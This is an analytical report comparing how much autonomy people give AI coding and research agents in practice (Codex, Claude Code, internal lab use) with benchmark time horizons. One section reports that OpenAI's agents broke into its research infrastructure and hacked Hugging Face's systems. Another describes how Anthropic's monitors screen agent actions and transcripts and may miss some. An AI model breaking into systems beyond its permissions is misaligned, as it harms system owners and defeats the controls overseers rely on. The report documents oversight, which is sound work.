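Task size is easier to compare with the time horizon than turn duration is, because it is already in hours of human work and needs no uncertain conversion factor. The main evidence comes from Johnston and colleagues, who found that 35.4% of individual Codex users sent at least one request in December 2025 that would take an experienced human an hour or more, and that 70.2% did so in May 2026. These shares imply that the median user's largest request of the month grew about fourfold in five months, faster than the time horizon. But some of this growth may come from people sending more requests, and two other data sets covering much of the same period show slower growth in delegated work.

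### How OpenAI estimated task size

OpenAI launched Codex in April 2025 as a command-line coding tool, and by mid-2026 people also used it for documents, data analysis and messages. Johnston and colleagues divided its users into individuals on personal plans, organisational users on business plans, and OpenAI staff. They estimated task size only for individuals, from a random 0.1% sample.

The estimates come from gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It was told to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced human would need to complete the request without AI, excluding waiting, approvals, builds and the agent's own running time. The monthly share of users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose twelvefold, from 2.1% in December to 25.6% in May. The study's abstract reports a "nearly tenfold" increase because it counts from the start of 2026, which implies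 a January share a little above 2.6%.

Users tend to make their largest requests at the start of a session. In May, the first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to hand over most of a job at once and then send narrower corrections.

### The median user's largest request

Shares above a threshold can't be compared directly with a time horizon, but an assumption about how request sizes are spread turns them into hours. A lognormal distribution is a natural choice for quantities that range from minutes to days. It means that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. The share of users whose largest request exceeds t hours is then

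share above t = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Two shares are enough to find μ and σ. In December, 35.4% of users were above one hour, which puts one hour 0.375 standard deviations above the centre. The 2.1% above eight hours puts eight hours 2.034 standard deviations above it. The logarithms of one and eight are 0 and 2.079, so

σ = 2.079 / (2.034 − 0.375) = 1.25

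μ = 0 − 0.375 × 1.25 = −0.47

The median is e^(−0.47), or 0.625 hours, about 37 minutes. The same calculation for May gives σ = 1.75 and μ = 0.93, and a median of about two and a half hours. The doubling time is

T = 5 × ln 2 / ln(2.53 / 0.625) ≈ 2.5 months

The calculation did not use the 30-minute share that OpenAI reports for May, so that share can test it. The fitted curve predicts that 82.3% of users sent a request of more than 30 minutes, and OpenAI reports 80.6%. Fitting the curve to the 30-minute share and either of the other two May shares gives a May median of 2.4 to 3.0 hours and a doubling time of 2.2 to 2.6 months. The December median is also fairly stable. It would be 36 minutes if 3% of users, rather than 2.1%, had sent a request of more than eight hours that month.

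The fitted curves also give the growth for users who delegate less or more than the median user.

| User's position | Largest request, December 2025 | Largest request, May 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 16 min | 47 min | 3.3 months |
| Median | 37 min | 2 h 32 min | 2.5 months |
| 75th percentile | 1 h 27 min | 8 h 16 min | 2.0 months |

The gap between heavy delegators and other users widened, as it did in Claude Code's turn durations, but here the median rose as well. The median user's largest request grew by a factor of four, while a time horizon that doubled every four months would have grown by a factor of 2.4 over the same five months. On these numbers, exercised autonomy was catching up with capability, but two and a half hours was still well below the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

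### Why the fourfold growth is probably too high

A user's largest request depends on how many requests the user sends, even if the typical request stays the same. Someone who draws 30 numbers from a hat will usually get a higher maximum than someone who draws ten. The size of this effect follows from the same distribution. If a user sends n independent requests, the median of the largest is the size that a single request stays below with probability 0.5^(1/n). For ten requests that is the 93.3rd percentile of single requests, and for 30 it is the 97.7th. These lie 1.50 and 2.00 standard deviations above the centre. If single requests have a spread of σ = 1.5, going from ten to 30 a month multiplies the largest one by

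e^(1.5 × (2.00 − 1.50)) ≈ 2.1

A tripling of requests per user would therefore explain about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 1.9-fold growth would have a doubling time of over five months, longer than the benchmark's. Requests per user would have to rise about ninefold to explain all of the growth. The published shares are not adjusted for the number of requests, so it is unclear whether the adjusted growth would be faster or slower than the benchmark's.

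The number of weekly Codex users also grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. If individual accounts grew at that rate, people who already used Codex on 1 January made up at most a fifth of users in May. Even if all of them sent a one-hour request that month, at least 63% of newcomers must have done so, compared with 35.4% of all users in December. So the growth in the share of users sending one-hour requests can't come only from experienced users learning to trust the agent.

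This differs from Claude Code, where Anthropic thinks newcomers held the averages down. One possible reason is that new Codex users brought different work. According to OpenAI, the number of individual users who are not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. A beginner might ask in one sentence for a complete app that would take a professional several days, while a developer might ask for a bug fix that would take perhaps ten minutes. If many newcomers made requests like the beginner's, the shares would rise even if no one changed how they delegate. Tracking the December users through May would show whether existing users delegated larger tasks over time.

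The accuracy of gpt-5-mini's time estimates matters more for the levels than for the growth rate. If it rated every task at twice its true length, the true medians would be 19 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, but the doubling time would still be 2.5 months. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score, so it can tell easy problems from hard ones. The estimates were generally longer than the recorded times, partly because the fastest solvers are elite competitors. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so the test is weak evidence of whether an "eight-hour" request would really take eight hours.

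Results for other models vary. METR checked its model-based estimates against 34 estimates by staff and found a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, which it contrasts with the 0.46 to 0.48 that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on software tasks. Random errors also distort a maximum more than an average, because a user's largest request will often be one that the model happened to overestimate. The more requests a user sends, the more chances there are for such an error.

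OpenAI also notes that the model has access to Codex transcripts, and calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". If the transcripts include the agent's work, the same request could look larger when the agent writes more code in response.

The Next Web objects that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which has a direct financial incentive to promote Codex. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because only OpenAI holds the conversations. However, the incentive does not obviously favour the particular numbers used here, since a company promoting Codex would have little reason to disclose how few of its customers use it.

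### Individuals, organisations and OpenAI staff

Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex by June 2026, compared with 17.3% of organisational users and nearly all of OpenAI's staff. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports that the organisational share was just above zero in August 2025. The estimates of task size therefore describe a small and unusually active minority of OpenAI's users.

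| June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who invoked a skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. The first row compares Codex with ChatGPT. A skill is a set of reusable instructions for a recurring job. Johnston and colleagues also found that 28.6% of the OpenAI staff who used Codex ran at least five of its agents at once at some point in the week. Someone running five agents delegates more than someone running one, but the size of their largest single request doesn't reflect this.

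On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That daily total had grown by nearly 88% since 7 April, a doubling time of 2.3 months. At the same percentile, the daily total grew by about 50% among individual users and 25% among organisational users. If those increases cover the same nine weeks, the doubling times are 3.7 and 6.6 months. The typical user outside OpenAI still ran Codex only intermittently.

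These totals rise with longer turns, more turns or more parallel agents, so running two agents instead of one would double an employee's total without giving either agent more independence. They also exclude scripts that start agents with nobody present. Runtime is good evidence that a few people delegate a lot of work, but weaker evidence of how long they leave an agent alone.

A few users also account for most of the agentic work in organisations. Engineers in OpenAI's client organisations produced an average of 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all their tokens combined. The two figures differ because most engineers had barely started using Codex, while the minority who had adopted it used it heavily.

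All three groups could use OpenAI's models, so Johnston and colleagues argue that the differences must come partly from the setting. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and share working methods. In legal, recruiting and similar departments, Codex's share of tokens rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions. Such a fast increase is hard to attribute to better models alone. Johnston and colleagues also observe that OpenAI's usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of outside organisations in mid-2026. If ordinary companies follow the same path, they would be between six months and a year behind.

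### Who makes the decisions in Claude Code

The closest comparison outside OpenAI is Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, which about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. It measured how much of each session's decision-making people left to the agent. A Claude model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed it to the person or to Claude.

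On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. METR's tasks resemble execution, because a written task sets the goal and a program determines what counts as finished. The time horizon therefore mostly measures skill at work that Claude Code's users had already handed over. If Claude's share of planning decisions rose, its autonomy in practice would increase, but the benchmark would hardly capture the change. Anthropic pooled the data from all seven months, so its averages can't show whether that share changed.

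The number of actions Claude takes per prompt depends on who makes the decisions. The average was about ten, and sessions typically had about four prompts. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, one in 270 more than 200, and one in 2,300 more than 500.

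Anthropic does report growth for one quantity, the economic value of the work. A model estimated what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide. The average rose by 27% between October and April, which is a doubling time of about 17 months:

T = 6 × ln 2 / ln 1.27 ≈ 17 months

This is about seven times as long as the doubling time for the largest Codex requests. Both figures may be right, because Anthropic's covers every session, including the many small ones, while OpenAI's covers only each user's largest request of the month. Anthropic's figure also measures price rather than hours, and Anthropic considers its estimates too coarse to read as dollar amounts. The comparison still suggests that typical delegated work grew much more slowly than the most ambitious delegated work.

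The changing mix of tasks doesn't explain the increase in estimated value. Sessions for fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while operating software grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. But the estimated value also rose within individual kinds of work, by 43% for building, 34% for operating and 32% for fixing. All three are above the overall rise of 27%, so other kinds of work must have gained less or the mix must have moved towards lower-value tasks.

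### Novices and experts

Anthropic's model also rated each user's expertise, from novice to expert, in the task at hand rather than in coding generally. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, and an accountant who knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce can count as an expert.

| | Novice sessions | Expert sessions |
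|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 |
| Claude's output per prompt | about 600 words | about 3,200 words |

Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions per instruction. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times in the raw figures. The effect of expertise itself is modest.

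Novices also succeeded less often. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if a model judges that the person got what they wanted and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher met it 28% to 33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Many real successes leave no hard evidence, so these rates are underestimates. Even so, counts of requests or actions include a lot of work that failed.

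The success gap supports Anthropic's view that knowing the problem helps people direct an agent. It also makes the Codex figures harder to interpret, because new users who were beginners at their tasks could have raised the share of eight-hour requests while succeeding at few of them.

### Work merged into the Codex repository

Epoch AI studied the merged pull requests (sets of code changes that other developers have accepted into the project) of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, which holds the code for the agent itself. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each pull request without AI. Epoch divided the median estimate among the days the contributor had worked on the pull request, then added up each person's hours for each day.

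| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days with 12 hours or more | Days with 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch's headline comparison is between 2% of days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. The 2% figure is based on only 101 days and has a 90% interval from 0.7% to 5.8%. The share fell before it rose, and nearly all of the growth happened after December 2025, during the same months as the growth in Codex requests.

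The table gives a growth rate without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Estimated work reached 12 hours on 7.3% of days in the last quarter of 2025, and 24 hours on 8.2% of days two quarters later. The amount of work that contributors reached on about one day in 13 therefore slightly more than doubled in about six months. This growth, among people who build the agent and use it without limits, is slower than the four-month doubling of the time horizon.

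A day's total can include several changes made by agents working in parallel and anything the contributor wrote by hand, so it doesn't measure the size of a single delegated task. Epoch also says its estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what engineers' spending on AI measures, many respondents described using agents for unfamiliar code or for tasks they would otherwise have put off. Only one of 44 said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Agents can therefore exercise more autonomy on larger tasks without saving an equal amount of labour.

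The three models' estimates of each change's size were closely correlated (0.95 to 0.98) but differed in scale. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also asked the models to imagine an engineer who already knows the codebase, whereas METR's contractors start without that knowledge and take much longer. A 24-hour day in Epoch's data could be several times longer on METR's scale, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the hours.

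### Success rates by task length

Most merged code has passed some kind of review, but the Codex shares include every request, whether or not the agent completed it. The best evidence on how success depends on task length in real use comes from Anthropic's January 2026 Index report, which covers one week in November 2025. A Claude model judged whether each conversation succeeded and estimated how long the task would take a person working alone. Anthropic averaged the results for each type of task in O*NET, the US government's database of what workers do.

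In the API data, success fell from about 60% for tasks of under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. Anthropic compares this with METR's figures of two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released after the sample was taken. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the fitted line would cross 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests this is because users in a conversation break long tasks into smaller steps and correct mistakes along the way.

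The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, and small errors would move both crossings substantially because the lines are so flat. API success falls by roughly three points for each additional hour, so a five-point error in the success rate would move the crossing by about an hour and a half. On Claude.ai, success falls by about one point an hour, so the same error would move the crossing by about five hours. Claude also graded its own work, and users tend to choose tasks they expect to succeed.

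There is only one such sample, so it gives no growth rate, but it helps to interpret the Codex requests. Extending the two lines to eight hours gives a success rate of about 35% in the API and 62% on Claude.ai. Codex users in May 2026 had newer and probably better agents, and a session with an agent is closer to a conversation than to a single API call. Even so, many of the eight-hour requests that a quarter of users sent that month probably did not produce eight hours' worth of finished work.

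## July to December 2026: developers measure their own agents and restrict some of them

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their own research they hand to agents. The share of research and development that Claude "leads" at Anthropic and the hours that agents run in OpenAI's research organisation both grew much faster than the time horizon. The length of research task that OpenAI's agents finish without human help seems to have grown slowly, if at all. OpenAI also restricted some of its agents that summer after they broke into systems they had no permission to enter.

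### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. The index rates the company's AI research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The definitions below come from Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

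| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, less than AL3 otherwise | Most of the work | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely | over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, plans, builds, tests and deploys the solution | Nothing | 0% |

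The share at AL4 was under 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes little difference. If February's share was 1%, the odds rose from 0.010 to 0.35 in six months, and the doubling time is

T = 6 × ln 2 / ln 35 ≈ 1.2 months

That is more than three times as fast as the time horizon, but the result depends heavily on the very small starting value. If the February figure had been 0.2%, the doubling time would be about 25 days.

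The share of work above a threshold also grows very fast when the bulk of the work moves up to the threshold, as happened with eight-hour Codex requests. In August about 10% of the work at Anthropic was below the AL3 line and 26% was above the AL4 line. If the automation levels of its tasks follow a bell curve with a constant spread, the two lines are 1.92 standard deviations apart, and going from 1% to 26% above the AL4 line takes a shift of 1.68 standard deviations. The typical task would then have moved up by a little less than one level in six months. That is a large change in how researchers work, but a level has no equivalent in hours, because Claude can lead a job that would take a person an hour or one that would take a week.

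Anthropic's own models rated evidence from Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. Changing the rating model could also shift the results. In the Economic Index, a different classifier moved the automation share by four points. Errors of that size would not explain the 25-point rise, but a model might still consistently overstate how much another copy of itself did.

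Outsiders may be able to check the index later. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor these metrics. It also expects the numbers to change if AI companies coordinate on slowing down.

### Who supervises 30,000 agents

AL4 still requires a person to supervise, but people appear to look at very few individual actions, judging by Anthropic's monitoring figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 700 a day.

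Another system reviews the transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in 1,000 are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. On those figures, about one transcript in every one to two million reaches a human through this monitoring. The researchers who start the agents presumably read some of their output too.

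The first monitor automatically decides whether to approve each action before it happens, which Claude Code asks its users to do by default. This could let agents run much longer, because nobody has to approve commands. The low rate of blocked actions may mean that agents rarely try anything forbidden, or that the monitor misses things.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

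According to the report, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Assuming an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each researcher. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time, so the ratio more than tripled in about two and a half months, a doubling time of about a month and a half or less.

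Some of this growth comes from running more agents in parallel, which raises the total without making any one agent more independent, as in the daily Codex totals. The number of researchers who run four or more agents at once is rising, and OpenAI counts subagents as agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

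Heavy users again accounted for much of the activity. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme that Epoch AI designed for AI research. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring experiments. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the output, which is consistent with the Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions.

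The best evidence on agents' independence comes from tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine. A model judged whether the agent succeeded in each session and estimated how long the task would have taken a human. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours of human work.

Even if agents had succeeded at every task of that length, they would have finished fewer than half of them without help. With an invented success rate of 80%, and interventions in 55% of successes, the unaided success rate would be

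0.80 × (1 − 0.55) = 36%

By METR's standard, which allows no human help, the 50% time horizon on these tasks would therefore be shorter than most of the tasks in that range. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours.

The intern claim is compatible with the intervention rate because OpenAI's definition includes human direction. An intern who needs advice twice during a three-day project is still useful. But the claim is about what agents can do with steering, so it does not imply a time horizon of several days.

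People sometimes intervene when an agent would have succeeded without help, as the interruptions in Claude Code showed, so the true unaided success rate could have been higher than these figures imply.

### Naam's fifteen-minute horizon

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that real research is much harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. On tasks that would take a human less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without intervention 86% of the time. He put the 80% horizon without human help at roughly 15 minutes for January to July, and said July's results were similar to the average for those months.

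Naam then compared this figure with what benchmarks would predict. METR's direct measurements were unreliable by mid-2026, so he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% horizons. This gave about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the figure from OpenAI's researchers. AI 2027, a scenario forecasting rapid AI progress, had predicted about 11 hours for July 2026, or 44 times the researchers' figure. Naam says the figures aren't directly comparable.

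Much of the gap could come from how people measure task length, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, the upper end of that range would account for the whole gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. The four-hour figure is also an extrapolation, and the pooled OpenAI data include older models from the beginning of the year.

The 15-minute estimate is rough. The shortest group of tasks in the data Naam cites is those under 15 minutes, and their success rate was above 80%. The point at which success drops to 80% depends on how one interpolates between that group and the next.

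For this comparison, the horizon's level matters less than whether it stayed flat. At a doubling time of four months, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in January would have reached about 42 minutes by July. OpenAI reported that success rates on tasks in several length groups generally increased over those months, which seems to contradict Naam. But OpenAI charted success and interventions separately, and its success rate includes tasks in which a person helped, while Naam's horizon counts only those in which nobody did.

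Agents and researchers together can complete more tasks even if agents complete no more on their own. In a hypothetical example, agents complete 60% of two-hour tasks in January, and people intervene in 30% of those successes. In July, agents complete 75%, and people intervene in 44% of the successes. Agents therefore complete 42% of the tasks without intervention in both months.

Naam's later calculation, which put OpenAI's figure at about 16 minutes, also suggests slow growth. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the writer Theo Jaffee read the data similarly, noting that agents could not yet fully automate even smaller research tasks.

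The result could be flat even if the models were improving. OpenAI's researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, so newer models may have faced harder work at the same estimated length. Researchers may also intervene more as they learn where agents go wrong, as experienced Claude Code users do.

The chart therefore measures something different from the time horizon, and its level doesn't contradict the benchmark. But it does conflict with the idea that people can automatically leave longer work entirely to an agent as the benchmark rises. If Naam is right about the growth rate, unaided success on real research tasks fell further behind the benchmark in 2026, while agents' total running time grew much faster than it did.

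### OpenAI's limits in July and August

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that the agents had also hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with a series of restrictions.

| When | What OpenAI did | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the container service (the isolated environments in which models act during training), then restored it with significant restrictions | Reinforcement-learning work in general |
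| After the incident, for two weeks | Paused reinforcement learning | Its latest models intended for deployment |
| 7 August | Required higher-security research environments, after preliminary evidence of possibly critical cyber capabilities | GPT-6 Astra |

Some research continued throughout, some resumed under stronger controls, and some remained paused. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to testing the new safety and security measures.

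These limits applied to OpenAI's own training and research, not to customers' agents. Because of them, reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply after 20 July while teams adapted their workflows. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%.

However, the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that decline. Those three numbers imply that Astra's share of the computing power in these workloads fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI takes this as evidence that computing power will move to other uses when new controls block one. Delegated work may shift in the same way. If a company restricts its strongest model, staff can give the task to the next strongest, so agents' working hours may hardly change even though the models doing the work are less capable.

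The restrictions did not visibly reduce the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers. The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday dates from mid-August, after all three restrictions had begun, and experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month. A larger supply of computing power probably helped. The restrictions may still have slowed growth, but nobody knows what these numbers would have been without them.

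The customer data can't show an effect, either. The Codex data on task size end in May, and Anthropic's Economic Index has had no update since June. The *SWE-chat* sessions run until September and their turn durations showed no clear trend, but those durations are for Claude Code, which OpenAI's restrictions would not have affected directly.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its measurements at the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Later in September, according to Reuters, the company disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly. Those reports could eventually show how often agents exceed their permissions, which none of the usage measures capture.

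### Capability measures from later in the year

METR's partly redacted October 2026 assessment of Anthropic looked at the effect of agents' work instead of its amount. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the report, gives the central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Noahpinion reports that METR guessed about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in late 2025.

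If that guess is right, agents at Anthropic do a lot of useful work, which makes the 26% in the Automation Index more believable. That wouldn't show that they work alone for long, because thousands of short tasks running in parallel could speed up research just as much.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes another shared measure, perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to below 0.8. Perplexity stays usable when benchmarks saturate. But it measures a model before anyone deploys it, so it can't show how much independence people give the model.

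The acceleration at Anthropic is also easier to see when its unreleased models are included. thezvi argues that, from the public models alone, one could still claim that progress has not sped up, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. Developers' staff may therefore have more capable agents than the public benchmark curve indicates. If so, comparing their growing use of agents with that curve would make exercised autonomy appear to keep up with capability better than it does.

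## Why exercised autonomy may grow at a different pace from capability

Agents in real use do less on their own than benchmarks suggest they could. The many explanations include that users want reliable results, checking takes time, and companies change slowly. Most of these explain why exercised autonomy is low, but fewer explain why it would grow at a different pace from the time horizon, because a factor that lowers autonomy by the same proportion every month doesn't change its doubling time.

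### Constant and changing factors

Let H be the time horizon and k the fraction of it that people use, so that exercised autonomy is k × H. Growth rates add, as they did when converting clock time to human time:

1/T(autonomy) = 1/T(H) + 1/T(k)

If k is constant, its term is zero and the two curves run parallel, however small k is. Suppose the horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months.

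| Fraction of the horizon that people use | Autonomy at the start | Autonomy after a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2 | 12 min | 96 min | 4 months |
| Stays at 0.05 | 3 min | 24 min | 4 months |
| Falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 12 min | 48 min | 6 months |
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 12 min | 192 min | 3 months |

If users insist on 80% success, the fraction is roughly 0.2, because the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon on a typical fitted curve. If they also split every job into four parts, the fraction drops to 0.05, but neither habit slows growth.

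Some fixed rules slow the growth of exercised autonomy. Most production agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If a company keeps that limit while the time horizon doubles, the fraction of the horizon its agents use halves. The same happens with jobs of a fixed size, such as explaining what a function does.

If people only delegate tasks that the model completes at least half the time, k can't exceed 1, so autonomy can grow faster than the horizon only for a limited time. Going from 0.2 to 1 takes 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at a four-month doubling time. After that, autonomy can grow no faster than the horizon. There is no such limit on how far k can fall, so autonomy can keep growing more slowly than the horizon indefinitely.

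### Required reliability

An 80% success requirement affects how fast usable task length grows only if users change the requirement. On the same fitted curve, the 90% horizon is about 8% of the 50% horizon. If users raised their requirement from 80% to 90%, usable task length would fall by a factor of 2.6, which would offset about five and a half months of progress if horizons double every four months.

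None of the deployment records track the success rate that users demand, so they can't show whether users become stricter as tasks get longer. Users might well do so, since a failed two-day job wastes more than a failed ten-minute one, but the closest evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI's researchers kept giving agents tasks of four to eight hours even though they had to step in on more than half of the successful ones. People seem to accept a low rate of unaided success when they can steer the agent. METR's 80% horizon can't show whether users become stricter either, because it measures only model performance.

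### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to merge

Most software benchmarks use automatic tests to check a model's work. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into its code, also care about documentation, style and whether a change breaks something else. METR has compared the two standards twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. These issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed tests it couldn't see 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All 15 had at least three of the five kinds of problem the reviewers looked for, and the four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own.

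The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. By these rough estimates, the agent's work could still save time, but a person would have had to fix it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger and better-controlled study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, without knowing which code came from a person. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that 68% to allow for reviewers' strictness and inconsistency.

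Even after this adjustment, the share of the models' work that maintainers accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, a statistically significant gap. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could close much of it.

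It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

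The gap in percentage points would also grow if maintainers accepted a constant share of what passes the tests. If they always accepted half, a rise in test scores from 40% to 80% would raise acceptance from 20% to 40%, and the gap would double from 20 points to 40. In METR's sample, the share of issues on which a model passed the tests rose from about a third for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about two thirds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and acceptance averaged about 57% of the test score. If that ratio had never changed, acceptance would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly than test scores, slightly more than the 9.6-point difference METR found. The slower rise is therefore not evidence that acceptance is falling further behind as a proportion of test scores.

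METR also converted both standards into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

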